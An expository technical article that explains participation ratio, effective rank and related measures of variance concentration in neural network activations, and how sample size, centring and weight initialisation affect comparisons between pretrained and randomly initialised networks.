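# Participation Ratio and Variance Concentration: Comparing the Geometry of Pretrained and Randomly Initialised Neural Networks

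## What is compared when a trained network is set beside an untrained one

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers at each layer, called activations. The activations vary from input to input, and this variation may run mostly along a few directions or spread over many. Researchers summarise the pattern with several measures. The best known is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the variation. A simpler one is the share of the total variance that lies along the direction with the most variance.

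A participation ratio or a measure of variance concentration is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often compute it for both a trained network and one of identical design whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are still random. The difference between the two values is meant to show how training changed the geometry of the activations. Whether it does depends on how the measures work, the geometry that random weights already produce, and what claim the researcher wants the difference to support.

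### From activations to variances

The activations of one layer on a set of inputs can be written as a table, called the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit (a single artificial neuron). Each row is also a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a thousand inputs make a cloud of a thousand points. The measures describe the shape of that cloud.

The calculation starts by subtracting from each column its own mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. Without this step a unit that is strongly active for every input could pass for one that varies. An example with four inputs and two units is small enough to do by hand:

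| Input | Unit A | Unit B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 1 |

The variance of a unit is the average of its squared centred values. For unit A that is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and unit B gives the same. The covariance of two units is the average of their products, here (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the units mostly rise and fall together. The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

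$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so the diagonal along which both units rise together is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the opposite diagonal has eigenvalue 1.

Each eigenvalue is also the variance of the cloud along its eigenvector. Inputs 1 and 2 lie on the first diagonal at a squared distance of 18 from the centre, and inputs 3 and 4 have coordinate zero on it, so the variance along it is (18 + 18 + 0 + 0)/4 = 9. The two eigenvalues add up to 10, the same as the variances of the two units, because rotating the axes doesn't change the total variance.

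Principal component analysis (PCA) does this in any number of dimensions. Its first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. The eigenvalues in descending order form the covariance spectrum, and each eigenvalue divided by their sum is that component's variance share. In the example, the shares are 90% (the top-component share) and 10%. The participation ratio is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100/82, or about 1.2, so the two-unit layer uses little more than one direction.

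### Where the measures came from

The participation ratio predates its use on neural networks. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) credit it to work on the physics of glass and to a later neuroscience paper. In the physics work, *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, Bell and Dean (1970) computed how the atoms of silica glass vibrate. They found that these vibrations extend less far through the material than the wave-like vibrations of a perfect crystal, and tend to be most confined at high frequencies and near the edges of frequency bands.

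The participation ratio measures how far a network's variance is confined to a few directions. *Structural, mechanical, and vibrational properties of particulate physical gels* (2021) gives a form of the ratio for vibrating particles, which equals 1 when all N particles vibrate equally and 1/N when only one moves. Multiplying it by N gives the number of particles that take part. The version for networks replaces each particle's share of the motion with each direction's share of the variance, so it counts directions instead. According to *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020), a practical reason to use the ratio for networks is that it doesn't require an arbitrary cut-off, such as the number of components that together reach 95% of the variance.

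Neuroscientists record many neurons at once and use the participation ratio to estimate how many independent patterns the recordings contain. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a use from 2010. The standard reference is *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017). Gao and colleagues analysed recordings from the motor areas of two monkeys that reached towards eight targets. The participation ratio was 7.1 for one recording, which had 109 units, and 4.6 for the other, which had 42.

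A low participation ratio in motor cortex can reflect a simple task rather than a simple system. Gao and colleagues proved that the ratio cannot exceed a ceiling that depends on the task. Activity changes smoothly over time and from one reach angle to the next, so a short reach to a few targets allows only a limited number of distinct patterns. They put the ceiling at 10.5 for the first monkey and 8.6 for the second, and they found that discarding a third or more of the recorded neurons left the dimensionality largely unchanged. They concluded that the activity is about as high-dimensional as the task and the activity's own smoothness permit. That seems a little too strong for the second monkey, whose ratio was 4.6, but the ceiling still changes how the ratios should be read. The first monkey's ratio of 7 is very small relative to the 109 neurons recorded, yet it is fairly large relative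 to the ceiling.

Machine learning researchers adopted the same calculation. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), for instance, applies it to the centred activations of a network's hidden layers and to weight matrices. As in neuroscience, the result needs a reference point, but machine learning researchers can compare a trained network with the same network before it learned anything, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

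### Pretrained weights and random weights

Pretraining is training a network on a large, general body of data before using it for a particular task. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). A time-series model may learn to fill in hidden stretches of a sequence of measurements. A researcher can then freeze the network's weights, so they no longer change, and use its activations as features for another task.

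A randomly initialised network has the same architecture as the pretrained one, but its weights are drawn from a probability distribution and have not been trained. It still maps different inputs to different points, and the number of layers, the way units combine their inputs and the way the network pools its results all shape the resulting cloud of points. Any measure taken on a pretrained network therefore mixes the effects of the architecture, the inputs and the learned weights. When both networks receive the same inputs, they differ only in their weights, so any difference between their clouds must come from the weights.

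*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compares seven pretrained time-series models with five randomly initialised copies of each. The pretrained and random versions used the same preprocessing, feature extraction and four kinds of classifier, tuned by the same procedure. Pretraining raised average accuracy for all seven models, by between 1.43 and 5.19 percentage points, but only one model's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. MOMENT-Small reached 70.3% with pretrained weights and 68.0% with random ones, so the pretrained figure alone could overstate the effect of pretraining.

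The result of the comparison depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, varied both in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. They passed 1,920 pieces of text through the frozen network and fitted one linear map that turned the activations at each token into a single number, so that every text became a curve. Then they matched each curve to its nearest neighbour in a bank of 10,000 real time series. With pretrained weights the curves matched 686 different series, and with random weights only 54. When they fed random tokens to the pretrained network, the number fell to 4, well below the 54 for the untrained network on real text. A comparison that changes both the weights and the inputs at once therefore cannot separate their effects on the variety in the activations.

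Comparing a trained network with an untrained one isolates the effect of the learned weights only if both are measured at the same layer, on the same inputs, and with the same centring. The comparison also needs several random draws of the untrained weights, since one draw may be unusual. Even then, a difference may reflect any property of the learned weights, including their magnitude. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suspect that magnitude accounts for some of the differences between a trained model and its starting point, so some of their controls redraw the weights at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

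### The linear probe

The two networks can be compared by variance and also by what a linear probe can predict from their activations. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a label, such as whether a film review is favourable, from frozen activations. It computes a weighted sum of the units, so if it succeeds on new examples, a flat boundary through the cloud of activations separates the labels. The probe can use any direction that separates the labels, including one with very little variance.

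Probe accuracy, like the participation ratio, needs a control. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus in the literature that an accuracy can be interpreted only relative to a declared control, and that a probe's failure shows only that a linear model could not recover the property at that layer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Probes trained on each layer of BERT, a pretrained language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than random guessing. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the later layers trended upwards. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did clearly better than the random copies.

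The other layers still carry much of the information, because it is already present in the vectors that stand for individual words and random layers pass it on. In a further test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and after a pass through layers of random weights a probe could still explain about 38%. Pretraining contributes whatever a probe can explain beyond that.

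### Three questions for one number

A network can score high on any one of three properties and low on the other two: how widely its variance spreads, how useful the directions it spreads along are for a task, and how well a person can interpret those directions. A single dimensionality figure therefore can't measure all three, though researchers often want it to.

The covariance spectrum describes spread, which can mean either how far apart points lie or how many directions they vary in. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics and converted the answers into vectors. Within each model, the answers about time lay closer together than those on any other topic. Yet the same answers varied in more directions than those on any other topic, as measured by the participation ratio. Most of them compared time to a river, and the small remaining variation was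 spread across many directions. The participation ratio does not depend on the overall scale of a cloud of points, so it cannot distinguish a tight cluster from a loose one of the same shape.

The covariance is computed without labels, so its eigenvalues do not measure how useful a direction is for a task. In the worked example, inputs 3 and 4 both have coordinate zero on the strong direction, so telling them apart depends entirely on the direction with 10% of the variance. Telling input 1 from input 2 depends entirely on the strong direction. The eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for both tasks.

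Some experiments therefore measure the participation ratio and the distance between classes separately. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) uses eight stimuli, six that follow a rule and two exceptions. It reports the participation ratio over all eight, and the distance between the classes along each of two axes, one defined by the rule and the other by the exceptions.

In comparisons of pretrained and random networks, too, the spread of a network's features does not reliably predict their usefulness. *When, Not How Much* (2026) compares six pretrained time-series models with randomised versions of themselves on effective rank, another soft count of directions, and on probes. Pretraining lowered effective rank most in Timer, whose pretrained features beat its random ones on only one of five datasets. Chronos-Bolt's rank fell by a comparable amount, but its pretrained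 features won on all five.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the aim of interpretability as an explanation of a model's outputs that a human can understand. A principal component is a weighted sum of units chosen for its variance, so it need not match a concept a person would recognise. A readable description also does not prove that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, on language models with trained and with random weights. A second language model described each feature in words, and they scored how well the description identified where the feature was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks. However, features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from the trained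 network became less tied to particular tokens in its later layers.

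## Participation ratio, effective rank and top-component share

In the worked example, the two-unit layer has a participation ratio (PR) of 1.2 and an effective rank of 1.4, so the choice of measure hardly matters. In a wider layer, the common measures can differ by a factor of several hundred.

Consider a layer of 1,000 units whose first principal component has half of the variance, while the other 999 components share the other half equally, at about 0.05% each. With p_i as the variance share of component i, six measures of this spectrum give the following values:

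| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Number of components with any variance | 1,000 |
| RankMe | $\exp(-\sum s_i \ln s_i)$, where $s_i = \sqrt{p_i}\,/\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}$ | 927 |
| 90% count | Smallest k for which $p_1 + \dots + p_k \geq 0.9$ | 801 |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$ | 63 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum p_i^2$ | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | $1/p_1$ | 2 |

The formula for PR is equivalent to the earlier one, because dividing every eigenvalue by their sum turns the squared sum over the sum of squares into 1/Σp_i². All six values are correct, and they differ mostly because the measures give different weight to the 999 small components.

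### Four averages of the same numbers

If every component were as large as component i, the layer would have 1/p_i components. That number is 2 for the top component and 1,998 for each of the others. Rank, effective rank, PR and stable rank all summarise these numbers, and the first three are averages in which each component counts in proportion to its variance. Since half of the variance lies in the top component and half in the rest, 2 and 1,998 get equal weight:

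- The arithmetic mean, (2 + 1,998)/2 = 1,000, is the rank.
- The geometric mean, √(2 × 1,998) ≈ 63.2, is the effective rank.
- The harmonic mean, 2/(1/2 + 1/1,998) ≈ 3.996, is the PR.
- The minimum, 2, is the stable rank.

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its numbers, which is why PR is only 4 although 999 directions carry half of the variance. The top component contributes 0.25 to the sum of squares, and the other 999 together contribute 0.00025.

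One formula covers all four measures:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Setting q to 0 gives the rank and setting it to 2 gives PR. The formula approaches the effective rank as q approaches 1, and the stable rank as q grows without limit. The logarithms of these numbers are the Rényi entropies, which include Shannon entropy at q = 1. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) explains that a higher q gives more weight to the large eigenvalues. Ecologists have long used the same numbers, which they call Hill numbers, to measure the effective number of species in a habitat. If half the trees in a wood are oaks and the rest belong to 999 rare species, setting q to 0 counts all 1,000 species equally, while a higher q gives the rare ones less weight.

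PR also has a probabilistic interpretation, which Balduzzi (2026) sets out in *Differential Functionalism*. If two components are picked independently at random, each with probability equal to its variance share, the chance of picking the same one twice is Σp_i², and PR is one divided by that chance. In the example, both picks land on the top component a quarter of the time, and a repeat among the others is very rare, so PR is about 4.

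The order of the four values is the same for every spectrum. The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Applied to the shares themselves, weighted by the shares, this gives

$$\ln \sum_i p_i \cdot p_i \;\geq\; \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Changing the sign of both sides and taking exponentials gives PR ≤ effective rank. Applied to the numbers 1/p_i over the r components with nonzero variance, the same fact gives

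$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{1}{p_i} \;\leq\; \ln \sum_i p_i \cdot \frac{1}{p_i} = \ln r$$

so effective rank ≤ rank. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proved this second inequality when they introduced the measure, and showed that the two sides are equal only if all nonzero values are equal. In that case all four measures agree. Four equal components, for instance, give 4 on each of them, so a PR of 4 is compatible with a spectrum that looks nothing like the one in the table.

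The measures differ much less when the variance falls off gradually. Roy and Vetterli work through a matrix of four variables arranged in a ring. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and opposite variables 0.25, the rank is 4, the effective rank 3.1, the PR 2.6 and the stable rank 1.8.

The value of 63 in the larger example is the hardest to picture, because the spectrum contains no group of 63 directions. Roy and Vetterli interpret it using an older theorem by Campbell. If we draw R independent vectors from a cloud with this spectrum and multiply together one component from each, in every possible combination, we get 1,000^R products, most of them negligible. For large R, we need roughly 63^R of these products to capture nearly all of the variance, which is a factor of 63 for each vector.

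Del Giudice recommends effective rank for general use and PR for researchers who want a conservative estimate. That advice may not carry over to neural networks, because Del Giudice's main example has 30 personality scores, whereas a network layer can have thousands of units and a long tail of tiny variances. If one component holds half the variance and m components share the other half equally, PR is 4m/(m + 1), which never reaches 4, and effective rank is 2√m. Increasing m from 999 to 99,900 leaves PR at about 4.0 but raises effective rank from 63 to 632. Whether this sensitivity is useful depends on whether the tail is signal or noise, which can't be determined from either measure, so it seems safer to report both.

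PR is more practical to compute than effective rank because it doesn't require the eigenvalues. Chun and colleagues write it as the squared trace of the covariance matrix (the sum of its diagonal) divided by the trace of the matrix's square. For a covariance matrix, this denominator equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. In the two-unit example, the trace is 10 and the squared entries add up to 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 = 82, so PR is again 100/82. Correlated units lower PR because, if the variances stay fixed, larger covariances of either sign increase the denominator but don't change the numerator.

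### What the top-component share implies

Papers often report only the top-component share, p_1. This is enough to put limits on PR. No component has a share larger than p_1, so

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\leq\; p_1 \sum_i p_i = p_1$$

The sum of squares also includes p_1² itself, so it cannot be smaller than p_1². Taking reciprocals gives

$$\frac{1}{p_1} \;\leq\; \mathrm{PR} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{p_1^2}$$

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) proves a more general version that also applies to the spectrum that remains after removing the largest eigenvalues.

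When the top share is 90%, PR is between 1.11 and 1.23, so the two measures are almost interchangeable. At 50%, PR can range from 2 to 4, and the example is near the upper end because its remaining variance is spread over many components. At 10%, the range is 10 to 100, so p_1 no longer constrains PR much.

The stable rank is the reciprocal of the top-component share, so the two carry the same information. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, show that NE Sum is identical to the stable rank once the activations are centred. Del Giudice considers the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes. For example, it is 2 for eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0 and also for eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1 and 0, while PR rises from 2 to 2.7 and effective rank from 2 to 2.8.

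### Counting components up to a threshold

The 90% count is easy to explain but depends heavily on the threshold. In the example, the top component alone explains 50% of the variance. Each further component adds only 0.05%, so reaching 80% takes 601 components, 90% takes 801 and 95% takes 901.

Real data can show a milder form of the disagreement between the 90% count and PR. In embeddings of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the first two components held 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and embedding model, while reaching 90% took between 60 and 110 components. Two components that together hold at least 25% add at least 2 × 0.125² ≈ 0.031 to the sum of squared variance shares, so PR was at most 32 for every topic. These clouds would therefore seem much higher-dimensional from the 90% count alone than from PR alone.

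Chun and colleagues, citing Gao and colleagues, connect the two measures with a rule of thumb: if PR is 7, the seven largest components typically explain 70% to 80% of the variance. The rule describes typical data and doesn't follow from the formula. In the 1,000-unit example, the four largest components explain just over 50%.

### Variances or singular values

RankMe applies the effective rank formula to the singular values of the activation matrix instead of the variances. For centred activations, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances. RankMe divides the singular values by their sum and adds a tiny constant to each for numerical stability. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed it for choosing between training runs of image models without labels, and they advise against using it to compare different training methods.

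The square root makes a large difference. In the example, the top component has 999 times the variance of any other component but only about 32 times the singular value. Its share therefore falls from 50% to 3%, the spectrum looks almost flat, and RankMe is 927 instead of 63.

Both numbers can be called the "effective rank", because Roy and Vetterli define the measure on the singular values of any matrix. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so their definition gives 63 for the covariance matrix and 927 for the activation matrix. If a paper reports an effective rank without naming the matrix, readers can't tell which one it used, and the difference can easily be larger than any effect of training.

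### The power-law exponent

Another way to summarise a spectrum is by how fast it falls. In many networks the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−α), so they lie near a straight line with slope −α when plotted on logarithmic axes. The larger α is, the more the variance is concentrated in a few components. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found such spectra in the intermediate layers of three families of image network. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in the primary visual cortex of macaques, as earlier work had found in mice, although the macaque data covered only 166 neurons.

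If a spectrum follows a power law exactly, α determines PR. Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, show that with infinitely many components

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\zeta(\alpha)^2}{\zeta(2\alpha)}$$

where ζ(α) is the Riemann zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α and so on. An α of 2 gives a PR of 2.5, and an α of 4 gives about 1.17. The formula only works for α above 1, because otherwise the sum in the numerator grows without limit. At α = 1 exactly, PR is about 34 with 1,000 components and 58 with 10,000. Exponents near 1 are the ones researchers often report, so two networks with the same α but different widths can have quite different PRs.

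The exponent also depends on which part of the spectrum the line is fitted to. Arputharaj and colleagues note this sensitivity and, for consistency, always use the eigenvalues from the tenth up to 90% of the layer's width. In the 1,000-unit example, the eigenvalues in that range are all equal, so the fit would give α = 0, the value for a perfectly even spectrum, and miss the component that holds half of the variance. The stable rank depends only on that component, so it doesn't show how the remaining variance is spread.

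### Changes that leave every measure the same

All of these measures depend only on the spectrum, so they are equal for any two clouds of points with the same spectrum. Rotating a cloud does not change the variance along each principal component, and multiplying all activations by the same number does not change the shares or α.

The measures also don't depend on which directions carry the variance. The spectrum in the example could come from 1,000 uncorrelated units, one of which varies far more than the others, or from 1,000 units that all rise and fall together, with smaller independent variation on top. Every value in the table would be the same in both cases. Likewise, a pretrained and a random network could have the same PR while their top components respond to completely different properties of the inputs.

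As the two-unit example showed, the eigenvalues do not depend on the task, so shuffling the input labels would change none of the measures.

Effective rank only partly determines the shape of a cloud of points. Del Giudice gives the example of a long, thin ellipsoid in three dimensions, with most of its variance along one axis and a little along each of the other two. Its effective rank is exactly 2. A flattened ellipsoid, which looks much more like the flat disc that a value of 2 might suggest, has an effective rank of 2.5.

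### Linear and intrinsic dimension

The covariance describes a cloud completely only if the points follow a multivariate normal distribution. If the points lie on a curved surface, their intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface, and the surface can extend in many more directions than that. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1 however much it winds, because a single number, the distance along it, identifies every point.

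De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show how large the gap can be. They study neurons whose responses follow a bell curve that peaks at each neuron's preferred value of a stimulus. If the stimulus is the direction an animal is facing, one angle determines the response of every neuron, so the activity traces a closed curve with intrinsic dimension 1 as the animal turns. If each neuron responds only to a narrow range of angles, directions far apart activate different neurons, and the curve must keep bending into new dimensions.

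The principal components of this curve are waves around the circle, a sine and a cosine for each whole number of cycles k. Their variance is proportional to exp(−(2πσk)²), where σ is the width of the bell curve as a fraction of the circle, so narrower bell curves need more waves. With enough neurons, PR is 3.3 when σ is 0.1 and 39 when σ is 0.01, while the intrinsic dimension is 1 in both cases. De and Chaudhuri find that the number of components needed for a fixed share of the variance also grows in proportion to 1/σ. That number grows exponentially with the number of stimulus variables and can reach many thousands.

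Intrinsic dimension can also be much larger than PR. A normally distributed cloud with the 1,000-component spectrum has intrinsic dimension 1,000, because the points vary independently in every direction, but its PR is 4. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) describes intrinsic dimension as a nonlinear analogue of PCA. That comparison works for rank, which the intrinsic dimension of a smooth surface can never exceed, but not for PR. Del Giudice is right that effective and intrinsic dimension measure different things.

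Estimating intrinsic dimension requires distances between neighbouring points instead of a covariance matrix. A common method, TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. If points are scattered evenly along a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of them. In ten dimensions, this is true for only about one point in 1,000, so TwoNN can estimate the dimension from the ratios. According to Arputharaj and colleagues, the estimate tends to be somewhat too low when the true dimension is above 20.

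The measured dimension also depends on scale. Recanatesi and colleagues illustrate this using a flat spiral with a little added noise. At very small distances, the noise makes the points look two-dimensional. At medium distances they form a line, and at large distances the spiral fills a plane. Computing PR only from points within a chosen radius, and varying that radius, reproduces all three stages.

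The difference between linear and intrinsic dimension does not necessarily measure how strongly the data are curved. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) compared the 90% count, the TwoNN estimate and a direct measure of curvature across the layers of ResNet18, an image network, and concluded that dimensionality and curvature need not be correlated.

### Different quantities with the same name

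Some papers use the term "participation ratio" for a calculation on a single vector. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, study image generators that receive the desired class as a vector c of 1,152 numbers. They compute

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

over the coordinates of that vector. For one model, REPA, the result was about 18, or 1.5% of the vector's length. In a smaller version of REPA this percentage fell from about 90% early in training to under 6%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the activations came to vary in fewer directions. What fell was the number of coordinates with large values in a typical vector.

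The participation ratio (PR) of a single activation vector can be high when the PR of the covariance across inputs is low, and vice versa. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and each of 1,000 inputs activates a different unit with equal strength. Each vector has one nonzero coordinate and therefore a PR of 1, but the covariance has a PR of 999. If instead all units share the same nonzero activation, which varies from input to input, each vector has a PR of 1,000 and the covariance has a PR of 1. Rotating the axes can also change the PR of a single vector, but it doesn't change the PR of the covariance.

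A similar confusion arises when a paper applies the PR formula to singular values without squaring them. For the spectrum in the table, this gives 532 instead of 4. Balduzzi squares the singular values, but the matrix is a Jacobian, which records how much a small change in each input changes each output. The result, which Balduzzi calls "transparency" or "effective rank", describes how a network responds to small changes around one input, not how its activations vary across many inputs.

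## How samples, centring and outlier units change the estimate

A participation ratio (PR) computed from 48 centred inputs cannot exceed 47, because 48 points span at most 47 dimensions. A small sample also lowers PR well before it reaches that limit. Chun and colleagues treat the measured activation matrix as a random sample of rows and columns from a much larger matrix. If the larger matrix has a PR of γ, and the sample has P inputs and Q units, then on average

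$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Electrical resistors in parallel follow the same rule, and the measured PR is below the smallest of P, Q and γ. For a layer of 4,096 units, the formula gives these values:

| Inputs | PR if γ = 50 | PR if γ = 500 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24 | 43 | 1.8 |
| 480 | 45 | 231 | 5.2 |
| 4,800 | 49 | 408 | 8.3 |

With 48 inputs, a tenfold difference in dimension produces less than a twofold difference in PR, so a pretrained and a random network could differ greatly in dimension and still have similar PRs. The table also shows that PRs from different sample sizes aren't comparable, since the same network could have a PR of 43 on one set of inputs and 231 on a larger one.

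### Where the bias comes from

The 1/P term is easiest to see if every activation vector has length 1 and we ignore centring. Then 1/PR is the average squared cosine between the activation vectors of two inputs, over all P² pairs. These include each input paired with itself, which always has a cosine of 1. With 48 inputs, the self-pairs are 48 of the 2,304 pairs, so they add 1/48, or about 0.021, to the average for any network. The pairs of different inputs add about 1/γ, which is 0.002 if γ is 500, so the measured value mostly reflects the number of inputs. The same argument applied to units gives the 1/Q term.

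The formula assumes that P, Q and γ are large, that all inputs have activation vectors of similar length, and that all units are similarly active. Chun and colleagues' derivation also omits centring. If a few inputs have much longer vectors than the rest, they dominate the average, which makes the sample effectively smaller. The derivation accounts for this by multiplying P by ψ, the square of the mean squared length divided by the mean fourth power of the length. If ψ is 0.5, the 48 inputs count as 24, and true dimensions of 50 and 500 give PRs of about 16 and 23.

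Solving the formula for γ works badly when PR is close to P. With 48 inputs, increasing PR from 42 to 45 raises the implied true dimension from about 370 to about 870.

Dividing PR by its maximum does not solve the problem either. For a true dimension of 50, the formula gives a divided value of 0.51 with 48 inputs and 0.09 with 480. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compares eight language models after dividing PR by the number of token vectors or the number of units, whichever is smaller, and reports that the ranking of the models is broadly stable across sample sizes. That is plausible, because for a fixed number of inputs a larger γ still gives a larger PR, but the sizes of the differences are less trustworthy than their order.

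### Correcting for small samples and noise

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by removing the terms that cause it. The numerator and denominator of PR are both averages of products of activations, and some of these products repeat an input or a unit where two independent ones are needed. The corrected estimator averages only the products in which all the inputs are distinct and so are the two units. In the simplified case above, this means leaving out the self-pairs. Centring introduces products of up to four inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs.

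The calculation is quick because it sums over all combinations and then subtracts those with repeats, rather than going through the allowed combinations one by one. The estimates of the numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias. Researchers can also correct for the sampling of inputs alone, which suits an artificial network because every unit in the layer is available.

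Noise biases PR upwards. If a signal has a variance of 1 along each of 10 directions in a 1,000-unit layer, adding noise with a variance of 0.01 along all 1,000 directions raises PR from 10 to 39.

To remove this bias, Chun and colleagues measure the response to every input twice and multiply activations from one trial by activations from the other. Noise that is independent between the trials averages to zero in these products, whereas squaring a single noisy activation always adds a positive contribution from the noise. The method does not remove noise that both trials share, such as slow drift in a brain recording.

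A frozen network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so a second pass would reveal no noise. Averaging over a small sample can still introduce it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) computes PR from each token's average activation over a sample of contexts, and this average is imprecise if the sample is small. The variance of a token's activations across contexts differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so the size of the error could also differ greatly. To address this, the paper uses a method similar to the two-trial method. It splits the contexts into two halves, averages the activations over each half and computes PR from the covariance between the two sets of averages.

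Chun and colleagues first tested their estimator on synthetic data with a known dimension of 50 and a little added noise. The estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 inputs and 100 units, the formula gives an ordinary PR of about 29.

They then used recordings from visual areas of mice, macaques and humans viewing natural images. Nobody knows the true dimension of this activity, so they took subsamples of the images and recording sites and checked whether the estimates changed. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant, while the ordinary PR changed with the number of images and the number of recording sites. The ordinary PR therefore cannot be right at every sample size, though the corrected estimate's stability does not prove that it is right.

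The last test used Llama 3, a language model, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Chun and colleagues recorded 4,096 units at the last token of each sentence. Correcting for the inputs alone worked as well as the full correction, and correcting for the units alone made hardly any difference. With a tenth of the sentences, or about 48, the ordinary PR was much too low. It still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as the corrected estimate did, but some of the finer differences between layers were lost.

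### A shared direction is different from concentrated variance

Centring can change PR much more than sample size does. Take 1,000 vectors of length 1, with a cosine of 0.9 between every two of them. Without centring, 1/PR is again the average squared cosine over all pairs:

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1 + 999{,}000 \times 0.81}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.810$$

This gives a PR of 1.23, which mostly reflects the direction that all the vectors share. Centring removes that direction and leaves equal variance along 999 directions, so PR becomes 999, the largest value that 1,000 centred inputs allow. A bigger sample of the same kind would give a bigger PR.

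Activations are anisotropic if they tend to point in a similar direction, so that the average cosine between them is high. Variance concentration describes how activations differ from their mean. The 1,000 vectors are strongly anisotropic, but their variance is not concentrated at all. Variance can also be concentrated without anisotropy. If half the activations lie at one point and half at the point opposite it across the origin, the average cosine is close to zero and PR is 1.

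The metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected show the difference in real data. The metaphors' vectors have length 1, so the total variance after centring is 1 minus the squared length of the mean vector. For metaphors about time, the topic with the highest PR, the average cosine between answers from the same model was 0.85 and the total variance was only 0.14.

Sparse autoencoders often contain dead features, which never activate on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that subtracting the mean activation removed the dead features caused by outliers. In Evo1, however, many features were still dead after centring. The paper links these to variance concentrated in a few principal components, which it measures with effective rank.

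Centring can change the direction of a trend. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) damaged the language model Qwen3-0.6B by fine-tuning it at 15 times the normal learning rate. The original RankMe, which uses uncentred activations, rose in two of the three runs, while the centred version fell in all three. Centring could also change the result of a comparison with random weights, because cosines between inputs can grow with depth in an untrained network and lower its uncentred PR.

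Papers should also state which mean they subtract. Subtracting each input's mean across units, instead of each unit's mean across inputs, gives what Chun and colleagues call the neuron dimensionality, which generally has a different value.

### A few very large activations

In many language models, a few units reach values at least a thousand times larger than typical activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these values occur in fixed units and at particular token positions. In some models they occur only at the first token, and in others they also occur at the first full stop or line break.

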